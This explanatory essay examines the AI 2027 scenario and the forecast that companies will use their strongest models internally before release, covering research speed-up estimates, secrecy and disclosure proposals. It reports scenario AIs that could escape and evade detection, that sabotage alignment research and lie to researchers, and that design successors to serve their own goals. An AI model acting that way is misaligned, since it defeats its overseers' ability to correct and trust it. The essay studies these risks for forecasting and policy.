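# AI 2027 and the Forecast That AI Companies Will Use Their Best Models Internally Before Releasing Them

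## What the scenario shows: which models stay inside the company, and who knows about them

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a scenario of how AI might develop between mid-2025 and about 2030. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose staff use their strongest models to build still stronger ones while the public gets older or smaller models. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, a small committee of people keeps control of it.

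Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the drafts in a livelier style. The other authors are Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They published the scenario on 3 April 2025. It was the first major release from the AI Futures Project, a new nonprofit that forecasts AI, according to the group's *About Us* page. The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again, many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a form of wargame, and on feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance or technical AI work. *AI 2027* is a forecast, not a recommendation. The authors think slowing down is a better choice than racing, but they do not endorse many of the other choices people make in either ending.

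Some parts of the story should be taken more literally than others. When they published AI 2027, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do whatever people can do. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI even odds of arriving, were somewhat later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, quicker than the authors expected but not something they felt safe ruling out.

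In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that he and his co-authors tried to write down what they thought most likely on the points that mattered most, which he named as the timeline, government involvement and misalignment (AI whose goals differ from those its developers meant to give it). They filled in more specific details because the format required them. Lifland recalled putting a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent on the particular goals that the AIs end up with. They also did not simply pick the most likely event for each month. That method would never include an upheaval with a 3 per cent chance every month, even though such an upheaval has about even odds of happening within two years.

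OpenBrain's initial lead of three to nine months over its rivals is one of the scenario's weaker guesses. When Lifland and Kokotajlo began drafting in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead of everyone else. By publication they could see the gap narrowing, but they left the lead in because changing it would have required revisions throughout the text. The release dates of individual models are also approximate. The authors expected a real company to release models more often than every eight months, but they left out incremental releases for brevity.

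### Withholding a model and keeping it secret

Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. Some definitions are narrower. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) limits the term to systems available only within the developing organisation, and Meta's definition, one of several in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), covers only models that no one but Meta personnel can use. The wider definition suits the scenario better because OpenBrain keeps using and improving Agent-1 after releasing it to the public. Internal users can also do more with a model than customers can. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* gives the example of a chatbot for outside customers, which cannot run code on the company's servers or change its production systems, whereas an internal research system might do both.

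Public release means making a model generally available to outside users. Access for a few chosen partners is restricted release.

Secrecy means keeping outsiders from knowing what a model can do, and a company can withhold a model without it. The public has never heard of Agent-4 until a leak in October 2027, after which people know a good deal about the model but still cannot use it. A company can also release a model and keep something about it secret, as in one ending where the public gets a superhuman model but isn't told that it has instructions to improve public sentiment about AI.

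### Measuring what internal use is worth

Using its models internally speeds up OpenBrain's research. AI 2027 measures this with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. A multiplier of 1.5 means that one week of research with AI yields as much progress as 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including waiting for experiments to run, so an AI that writes code 100 times faster than a person does not produce a multiplier of 100.

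The multiplier covers only better algorithms, however, which the authors estimate account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace. A multiplier of *m* therefore speeds up overall progress by a factor of about (*m* + 1)/2. A multiplier of 4 gives 2.5 and a multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, which the authors round to 2 and 5.

The multiplier is also relative to the pace of human researchers. Suppose human researchers halve the cost of training a model of a given quality every year, and the multiplier then jumps to 100. The cost would halve every 3.65 days, but only until the company reached the limits that human researchers would eventually have reached. If those limits were five to ten years away at the human pace, the company would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

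### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

In late 2025 OpenBrain's latest public model is Agent-0, but the company's staff are already working with Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research. By early 2026 they are improving their algorithms 50 per cent faster than they would without AI. Then several competitors' public models match or beat Agent-0, and OpenBrain releases Agent-1. Late in 2026, with rivals closing in again, it releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much. So far the gap between the company's best model and the public's is fairly ordinary, lasting some months until a release closes it.

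That changes in January 2027 with Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress and is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The company cites this danger when it decides to keep the model in-house, and it also wants to use Agent-2 for research.

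With thousands of Agent-2 copies at work, OpenBrain produces Agent-3 in March. Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, which AI 2027 defines as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AGI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. The multiplier on algorithmic progress is only 4 at first, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and other parts of the work become bottlenecks, but it reaches 10 by June. In May, OpenBrain has still released neither Agent-2 nor Agent-3 and has no near-term plans to.

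In July, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to the public. It is a distilled model, a smaller and cheaper one trained to imitate a larger one. It is less capable than Agent-3 and costs a tenth as much, but is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. OpenBrain announces at the same time that it has achieved AGI. The company is again responding to competition, as trailing American companies have just released models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. Every OpenBrain release in 2026 and 2027 follows this pattern, so Lifland's admission about the lead matters because, by the scenario's logic, closer rivals would have made OpenBrain release its models sooner.

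Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 of them at about fifty times human speed. The company now makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

| Model | Date | Progress multiplier | Use inside OpenBrain | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 1.5 in early 2026; 2 by January 2027 | AI research, before and after release | Public from early 2026 |
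| Agent-1-mini | Late 2026 | – | – | Public from late 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | Teams of AI researchers under human managers; training data for Agent-3 | Withheld |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4; 10 by June; 25 by August | Coding, experiments, later advice on strategy | Withheld; limited access for close allies in August |
| Agent-3-mini | July 2027 | – | – | Public from July 2027, with the announcement of AGI |
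| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 | Nearly all research; cybersecurity | Withheld; public learns of it from a leak in October |
| Agent-5 (race ending) | November 2027 | – | Research, then most decisions | Officials from December 2027; public by mid-2028 |
| Safer-4 (slowdown ending) | April 2028 | – | Research; advice to government | Smaller version public from May 2028 |

The gap between internal and public models in 2027 is never enormous when measured in months. In July, rival models are about half a year behind OpenBrain. But at a multiplier of 10, a month brings ten months of ordinary algorithmic progress, and at 50 it brings more than four years. The capability gap therefore grows even if the lag in months stays the same. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that outsiders also lose track because the models are best at AI research, which few people outside an AI company would see them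 do.

### The silo

AI 2027 calls the group that knows Agent-2's full capabilities the silo. It includes 200 people at OpenBrain: 140 from the team that makes models more capable, 25 from security, monitoring and control, 15 who test for dangerous capabilities, 10 who work on alignment and 10 executives. OpenBrain had about 3,000 staff a year earlier, so most of its employees are outside the silo. The other members are 50 federal officials. Fifteen work at the White House, ten each at the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and five at the US AI Safety Institute, the government's body for testing advanced models.

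In the scenario, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute in February 2027, because it wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch. By May, the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3. In response, the administration moves AI from fifth to second on its list of priorities, adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract, and later puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. People often misread the scenario as one in which a company hides its models from the government. This is a serious error because Lifland listed government involvement as one of the three things in the forecast that were meant to be most likely.

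The officials depend on OpenBrain for much of what they know. In August, the company assures the President that its systems are fully obedient. Within weeks, its own alignment researchers write a memo about evidence to the contrary.

Congress has no one in the silo, and AI 2027 describes it as too poorly informed to stop the company. The public can buy Agent-1 and later Agent-3-mini, but doesn't know about the more advanced models that OpenBrain keeps internal. America's allies are mostly in the same position, including Britain, whose AI safety institute had an agreement with the company that did not cover internal use. The White House gives its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance some useful information and limited access to Agent-3, but not until August.

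China's leaders are far better informed because they have had spies inside OpenBrain for years. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They also learn of Agent-3's design and the plans for Agent-4 before the United States uses wiretaps to catch the last spy in August. For most of 2027, the Chinese government has a working copy of a model that members of Congress cannot use and have not been briefed on.

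### The leak and the two endings

In September, tests suggest that Agent-4 is quietly sabotaging research into its own alignment. A whistleblower passes the researchers' memo to the *New York Times* in October, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas. Foreign allies are furious to learn that the Americans have been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives, and the researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. The dispute is over whether the company itself should keep using the model, not whether to release it to the public. The story branches at the committee's 6 to 4 vote.

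In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals, and OpenBrain deploys it internally in November 2027. In December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress get restricted access, while a wider circle in business, government and the media can choose among products that Agent-5 has designed. The general public gets Agent-5 by mid-2028, after a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) shows that it would refuse malicious requests from users. *AI 2027* gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control, so the public release comes too late for outside scrutiny to change much.

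In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to reassess. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, shuts Agent-4 down after they catch it lying, and builds a more transparent line of models, beginning with Safer-1. Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20, down from the 70 that Agent-4 had reached. By April 2028 OpenBrain has built Safer-4, a superintelligence. In May the President tells the public that superhuman AI exists, and OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 to the public. At town halls that September, voters are still asking the Vice President who controls the AIs, and he alludes to the Oversight Committee without giving details.

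## Why a company would use its best model rather than sell it

AI 2027 gives five reasons for OpenBrain to keep its best model internal, spread across the story and its footnotes: the gains from using AI to do AI research compound, customers compete with researchers for computing power, a company with a big lead loses little by waiting, a model still in training is not ready to sell, and the model's danger is a respectable excuse for withholding it. The first reason matters most. If AI barely speeds up AI research, a company gains little by keeping its best model to itself, and the other reasons explain only an ordinary delay before launch.

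### AI speeds up AI research, and the gains compound

OpenBrain hopes to start an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Agent-2 is better at carrying out experiments than at "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running. Its taste only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. Taste is hard to train because feedback is slow and data are scarce. But once Agent-3 has automated coding, OpenBrain can quickly build exercises to train Agent-3's taste.

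One objection is that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and adding AI researchers does not add chips. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, makes this argument in its 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. If research effort were the only input, Epoch AI would consider a self-sustaining software explosion about as likely as not. But it thinks effort and experiments probably complement each other, so more of one helps little without more of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is lower when one input is harder to replace with another. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Epoch AI argues that a similar value for research effort and experiments would stop the explosion before software became even ten times more efficient.

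In the textbook formula, with an elasticity of 0.7 and the two inputs weighted equally, unlimited researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would speed up research about fivefold at most. OpenBrain's multiplier is below that limit in March 2027, at 4, but far above it in September, at 50.

AI 2027 does allow for bottlenecks. It calls the 4 an uncertain best guess, and it limits Agent-4's multiplier to 50 because OpenBrain is short of computing power for experiments. Epoch AI concedes that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research. It also pointed out that decades of automating programming had produced no dramatic acceleration, which was a fair point in 2025, but newer evidence has weakened it.

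### Evidence that research has sped up

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside evidence on the question, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the material METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

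Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. On that index, progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

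Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026) works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

1. Capability depends on both algorithms and computing power. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Given the uncertainty, Cotra works with 2 to 3.
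2. Labour is only one input to better algorithms. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must grow four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement to roughly tenfold.

Anthropic's staff, in informal self-reports, put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

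Cotra's square-root rule puts no ceiling on the speed-up, while the formula with an elasticity of 0.7 does. For a tenfold increase in labour, the rule gives 3.2 times the usual pace of algorithmic progress and the formula gives 2.4, a difference far smaller than METR's margin of error. For a ten-thousandfold increase, the rule gives 100 times the usual pace and the formula just under 5. Measurements from 2026 therefore support the early part of the scenario's speed-up but don't show whether the later part is possible.

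It is also unclear whether AI caused the acceleration. In a comment on the METR assessment, posted in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out that the pace of OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed a similar change of pace only in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic was getting the same one-off gain from large-scale reasoning training a year later. METR had reasons for crediting AI, but outsiders can't weigh them because Anthropic redacted them.

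Unreleased models also affect how people measure the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule that reading out, while nostalgebraist thinks the change is visible even in public data. If Mowshowitz is right, the public already has the delayed view of the frontier that Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted, because the best evidence is inside the companies.

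OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, show an even sharper change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a mundane explanation here as well, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Loss is also only a partial measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models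 to write code and solve science problems.

Tests of the models give mixed results. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. In METR's original plot, time horizons doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but judgement lags. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The scenario has the same imbalance in early 2027, when coding ability advances much faster than research taste.

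### How the authors revised their dates

The authors' forecasts moved later and then earlier. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when they began writing AI 2027 and had moved later by the time it was published. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for an automated coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The scenario reaches a similar milestone, Agent-3, in March 2027.

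In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder earlier, to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also began using company revenue and how much AI speeds up coders as evidence, alongside time horizons.

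In November, five days after the METR assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically, which put reality five months ahead of AI 2027. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means roughly that a company would choose the AI working alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

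The METR assessment was the largest single source for this revision, so the revision is not independent evidence of the speed-up. The five-month figure also depends on the method. If half of progress comes from computing power, a pace of 1.7 implies a multiplier of 2.4. OpenBrain passes that multiplier around January 2027, so this simpler calculation puts reality about two months ahead of the scenario.

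### Customers compete with researchers for computing power

Chips that are serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. AI 2027 explains this in a footnote on Agent-3-mini, which OpenBrain distils from Agent-3 so that the public model takes less computing power to run and doesn't slow the company's internal work. AI 2027 estimates that OpenBrain needs only 6 per cent of its computing power to run 200,000 copies of Agent-3 for itself. Public demand for the full model could easily take more than that, leaving less for experiments.

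But revenue from customers also pays for chips. *AI 2027* estimates that about half of AI progress comes from computing power, so a company that gave up revenue to improve its algorithms faster could lose progress by buying fewer chips. Giving up revenue would also be expensive because it is growing so fast. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 that Todd covers.

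Epoch AI argues that most of AI's value will come from work other than research. It attributes only about 20 per cent of growth in American labour productivity since 1988 to research and development. The economy spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, and much of the benefit of research goes to firms other than the one that paid for it. Epoch AI concludes that AI companies will earn more by automating ordinary office work than by automating research. It adds that any AI able to take over a researcher's whole job could do most other jobs too, so the public would see waves of automation long before an intelligence explosion.

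These figures describe research across the whole economy, whereas OpenBrain's choice concerns only AI research. Better algorithms improve everything the company will later sell, and AI research happens largely on computers, unlike the medical research Epoch AI cites to show how much hands-on work scientists do. The point about who benefits is harder to dismiss, because if rivals soon copy OpenBrain's discoveries, the company will have given up sales for gains it must share with them.

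In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps selling Agent-1 and the mini models while its researchers use something better. The commercial objection is therefore strong against a company that withdraws from the market but much weaker against one that sells last year's model. Selling last year's model works only while customers still want it, which depends on what competitors are offering.

### A large lead makes withholding cheap

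OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead, so for a while even its second-best model can match or beat what its rivals sell. To estimate how much progress a company can hide during that time, suppose it releases its best model and then withholds every improvement for six months. As before, a multiplier of *m* speeds up overall progress by a factor of about (*m* + 1)/2.

| Multiplier *m* | Overall speed | Ordinary progress hidden in six months |
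|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 months |
| 3 | 2 | 12 months |
| 10 | 5.5 | 33 months |

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it ignores diminishing returns and holds *m* fixed for the whole period, whereas OpenBrain's multiplier climbs from 3 to 25 between January and August 2027. The scenario's own figures are rounder.

The table compares the company with the public, but the company's lead over a rival also depends on the rival's multiplier. In half a year, a company with a multiplier of 10 gains 21 months of ordinary progress on a competitor with a multiplier of 3, and nothing on a competitor that also has 10. The scenario therefore requires OpenBrain's internal models to be better than its rivals' internal models, not just better than the models those rivals sell.

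Real leads have not been that secure. On nostalgebraist's reading of the index, OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 let it dominate the frontier until Anthropic also sped up and took its place. A company's ideas can also spread to its rivals. In the scenario, OpenBrain's staff still go to parties and share houses with employees of other AI companies in May 2027, and many of the company's algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Kokotajlo and colleagues present this mainly as a security problem with China, but American rivals could learn from the same conversations. Security clearances and wiretaps are introduced later, and the clearance rules also apply to some of the trailing companies.

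AI 2027 also gives open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a very small role. In early 2026, one is among the models that match Agent-0, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. Open-weight models then play no part in the competition that drives the releases of 2027. Leaving them out makes it more attractive for OpenBrain to withhold its best model. Todd observes that competition from open-source models pushes prices down, and cheap, capable alternatives would reduce OpenBrain's income from its older models.

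Kokotajlo and colleagues' best answer is that release dates make rivals look closer than they are. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. They think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and had something about as good as R1 well before the launch. This supports a hidden lead of some months, but it does not show that the lead would last through a year in which every company used AI to speed up its own research.

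In AI 2027, competition already leads OpenBrain to release a model whenever rivals catch up. Closer competition would shorten the time between internal use and public release, but it would not necessarily close the gap in capability. At a progress multiplier of 10, withholding a model for even two months hides eleven months of ordinary progress.

### A model that is still improving is not ready to sell

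When OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 internal in January 2027, it is still getting large returns from further training. In another footnote, AI 2027 says that the company therefore has no particular reason to release a product yet, and that a few months often pass between internal results and a launch anyway, partly because of red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

But a company could sell a snapshot of the model and keep training it. OpenBrain does something close to this with Agent-1, which it keeps improving for its own use. Unfinished training explains why a launch is late, but it cannot explain why OpenBrain still has no near-term plans in May to release either Agent-2 or Agent-3.

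Testing may matter more as research speeds up. With a multiplier of 10, three months of checks would mean that the public version launched more than 16 months of ordinary progress behind the model in use internally. OpenBrain's team also puts less emphasis on preventing misuse of Agent-3 because outsiders won't have access to it, so a later release would require more of that work. But testing does not seem to be what delays OpenBrain's releases. When competitors force it to release a model in July, it gives Agent-3-mini to outside evaluators only a week before launch.

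### Danger gives a respectable reason

In AI 2027, OpenBrain cites Agent-2's dangers as its reason for withholding the model. The danger is real, since Agent-2 might be able to copy itself and evade detection if it escaped. But AI 2027 puts "dangers" and "responsibly" in quotation marks and adds in parentheses that OpenBrain in fact wants to focus on internal research. The quotation marks signal that OpenBrain had other grounds for the decision than the danger it cites.

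Kokotajlo and colleagues explain their objection in a longer footnote. For years, safety researchers have discussed automated AI research as the most important dangerous capability. Their main fear is that a company would use its models internally to speed up research until people could no longer follow what was happening or work out how to make it safe. OpenBrain cites the same capability as a reason not to inform the public, while continuing the internal use that worried the researchers.

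This may be too cynical. A company that sincerely feared misuse would also refuse to sell a model that could hack into servers, and it might believe that using the model for research was the quickest way to make it safe. Withholding the model fits either motive, so OpenBrain's other choices are better evidence. It runs thousands of copies of Agent-2, although the safety team's finding was about what would happen if the model got out, and China steals the weights within weeks. In July, evaluators find that Agent-3-mini, once retrained on public data, looks alarmingly good at helping amateurs design a bioweapon. OpenBrain's rivals are closing in by then, and it sells the model anyway, relying on the model's resistance to jailbreaks and on keeping the weights on its own servers.

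## Who is told, and whether secrecy can be defended

A company may have good reason to delay releasing a dangerous model, but it doesn't follow that it should hide what the model can do. Kokotajlo discusses this in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 AI Futures Project essay that he had kept in draft for a year. He predicts that companies will hide AGI and makes the independent moral claim that they should not.

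Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a capability three to nine months after first having it. He expected leaders to wait longer once they had AGI, and to use it in the meantime to build stronger systems. They would wait because they feared a public backlash and rivals racing harder, and perhaps, privately, being shut down. These are reasons to keep a capability secret rather than to withhold a model.

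Kokotajlo expects that a company could keep such a secret, partly because automated research needs fewer people than Google's Dragonfly and Maven projects did. Dragonfly was a censored search engine for China, Maven analysed drone imagery for the Pentagon, and both leaked. There are still good reasons to doubt that secrecy would hold. Employees talk, and Kokotajlo says concealment would be hard if training AGI required learning from millions of customers. Investors want to know what they are paying for, though a company could keep raising money by selling older models, as OpenBrain does. Satellites can photograph data centres, but the photographs don't show what the chips are doing.

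Even a short period of secrecy can matter. In AI 2027, the public learns about Agent-4 roughly a month after it arrives, and by then OpenBrain has made as much algorithmic progress as would ordinarily take years.

### Why a company would tell the White House

Kokotajlo expects the President to know about the project. He argues that even leaders who were working against all of humanity would want to include the White House. If the President first heard about the project from a whistleblower, he might shut it down, but if the company had already briefed him and asked for help keeping the technology from China, he would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House could also help prevent leaks or discredit the leakers. The President could not judge the company's safety case himself, and he would hesitate to bring in many outside experts because each one might leak.

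Kokotajlo and colleagues give more ordinary reasons in a footnote to the scenario. The White House can cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps slow down competitors. They think Congress and the courts are too slow, and too divided or deferential, to stop OpenBrain.

The scenario also shows that telling the President protects the project better than it protects the people running it. After the October leak, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's CEO. It then announces that the company had been out of control until the government stepped in, although OpenBrain had been briefing officials since February.

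### The argument against secrecy

Kokotajlo's moral argument starts from how few people would be involved. A few dozen would be responsible for making the newest AI safe and checking whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

Many of their decisions would be political or moral as well as technical. They would have to decide whether the AI should always obey its developers or expose them if they become corrupt, and whose side it should take in a conflict between the company and the government. They would also have to decide whether the security team may use it to find out which employees are leaking, and whether to accept a delay and a less powerful AI in exchange for a redesign that would let researchers monitor its thoughts.

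Kokotajlo thinks this group would probably end up trusting a misaligned system. Many alignment failures are easy enough to notice and fix, but some would lead the system to prevent people from noticing them. Once an AI is more capable than its overseers and has wide access, one such failure could be catastrophic. He compares the problem with rocketry, where SpaceX's engineers had well-understood physics and detailed simulations, and their Starship rockets still blew up. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a neural network will acquire. The people in charge would also have a motive to believe that they hadn't been taking huge risks. Kokotajlo estimates the odds of different kinds of misalignment, but his figures are hard to use because they add up to 95 per cent and include two categories that his list doesn't define.

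If the AI did turn out to be aligned, the same few people would control it and could instruct it to help them take over the US government. Kokotajlo also considers smaller temptations. For example, leaders might fear that they would be put on trial for earlier recklessness if they gave up power, and ask their AIs how to avoid a trial. This part of the argument applies even if alignment is easy, in which case who gives the orders is a greater concern.

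The claim that a small group would miss the problem fits the essay better than it fits AI 2027. OpenBrain's alignment researchers notice the signs of sabotage but lack the authority to stop Agent-4. In the race ending, the company keeps using the model even after the leak. So openness may improve such decisions without guaranteeing good ones.

### The Manhattan Project and the race with China

Kokotajlo's main precedent for secrecy about AGI is the Manhattan Project. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would cut its funding, yet Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. Kokotajlo expects secrecy about AGI to fail in the same way, keeping information from the American public but not from the Chinese government. In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he said that security staff at AI companies had told him China had probably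 already penetrated the companies.

The Manhattan Project is a less helpful precedent on safety. Some of its physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. Working in a small group and in secret, they did the calculations and correctly concluded that it would not. Kokotajlo expects equally grave arguments inside an AGI project, but with "fewer calculations and more speculation". His case for outside critics is therefore strongest on questions that nobody can settle by calculation.

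Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous. He expected it to cause an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI aggressively to seize power. The best hope seemed to be that responsible people would build AGI first. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces, and that even well-meaning winners would be tempted to abuse their power.

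Whether rivals are already racing as fast as they can depends on the date. In AI 2027, China's leader doesn't commit fully to AI until mid-2026, after hawks warn him that he can no longer ignore the race. News of an American breakthrough before then might have made him act sooner. By the time OpenBrain withholds Agent-2, over 80 per cent of China's new AI chips are going to one national site, so an announcement could do much less to speed China up. Kokotajlo's new view is more convincing for AGI than for the models that come before it.

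### What Kokotajlo would have companies disclose

Kokotajlo doesn't want companies to publish their weights, which would give terrorists the model. He wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, and scientists to be able to study them. The AI Futures Project essay has four main proposals:

- CEOs would say publicly that building AGI in secret, if it proves possible, would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it. A CEO who thinks it impossible gives up nothing by promising.
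- Once its models reached agreed benchmark scores, a company would publish its best internal results on all the capabilities of interest.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model that the company still used internally.
- The company would publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite comments. Employees could criticise it on social media without having their posts vetted first.

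Kokotajlo estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into safety. The top of that range matches the scenario, where ten people in the silo work on alignment. But the number of researchers is a poor guide if they can't share what they find. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post by someone who had just run a months-long process to inform the public about loss-of-control risk, objects that evaluators such as METR must justify in advance every piece of information they want to share.

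Kokotajlo had already proposed a milder version with Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (TIME, 2024). They disagreed about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor had just vetoed, but agreed on four measures. Companies would tell the public when they first observed a major new capability, and would publish the goals and principles they train models to follow. They would also publish safety cases, redacted where necessary, so that the public and scientists could evaluate them. Regulators would not have to approve the safety cases. The law would protect whistleblowers.

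Under the first measure, a company would disclose that it had a capability but not how it achieved it. The federal AI Safety Institute could announce the capability without naming the company. The duty would begin when the company observed the capability, so delaying a release would not delay the disclosure. The requirement that the institute publish what it learned would matter because in AI 2027 the institute has staff in the silo, yet the public is no better informed.

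### Which objections apply to disclosure

Objections to openness often confuse letting people use a model with telling them what it can do. The table separates the measures by how much each would help someone misuse the model or catch up with the company.

| Measure | Help with misuse | Help for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing capability scores | Almost none | Shows what is possible, but not how |
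| Publishing a safety case | Little, with redactions | Some methods, unless redacted |
| Monitored access for researchers | Some, if monitoring fails | Outputs that rivals could train on |
| Public release | More, with far more users to monitor | The same outputs, in larger quantities |
| Publishing the weights | Most, and the company can't take them back | A working copy |

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it could help American competitors. The Manhattan Project had no domestic rivals, and companies probably don't spy on one another as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the project. An announcement could show competitors and open-weight developers which research to pursue and help them raise money for it. If the leading company were also the most careful, disclosure would reduce its lead over less careful companies.

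People in the industry may have a fair idea of what is happening anyway, though. The public mostly does not, and without a credible source it can dismiss rumours as hype. It is unclear how much a bare capability score would speed up rivals, and Kokotajlo's essay gives no estimate. But rivals would learn much less from the score than from access to the model, so the objection is weaker against his second proposal than against his third.

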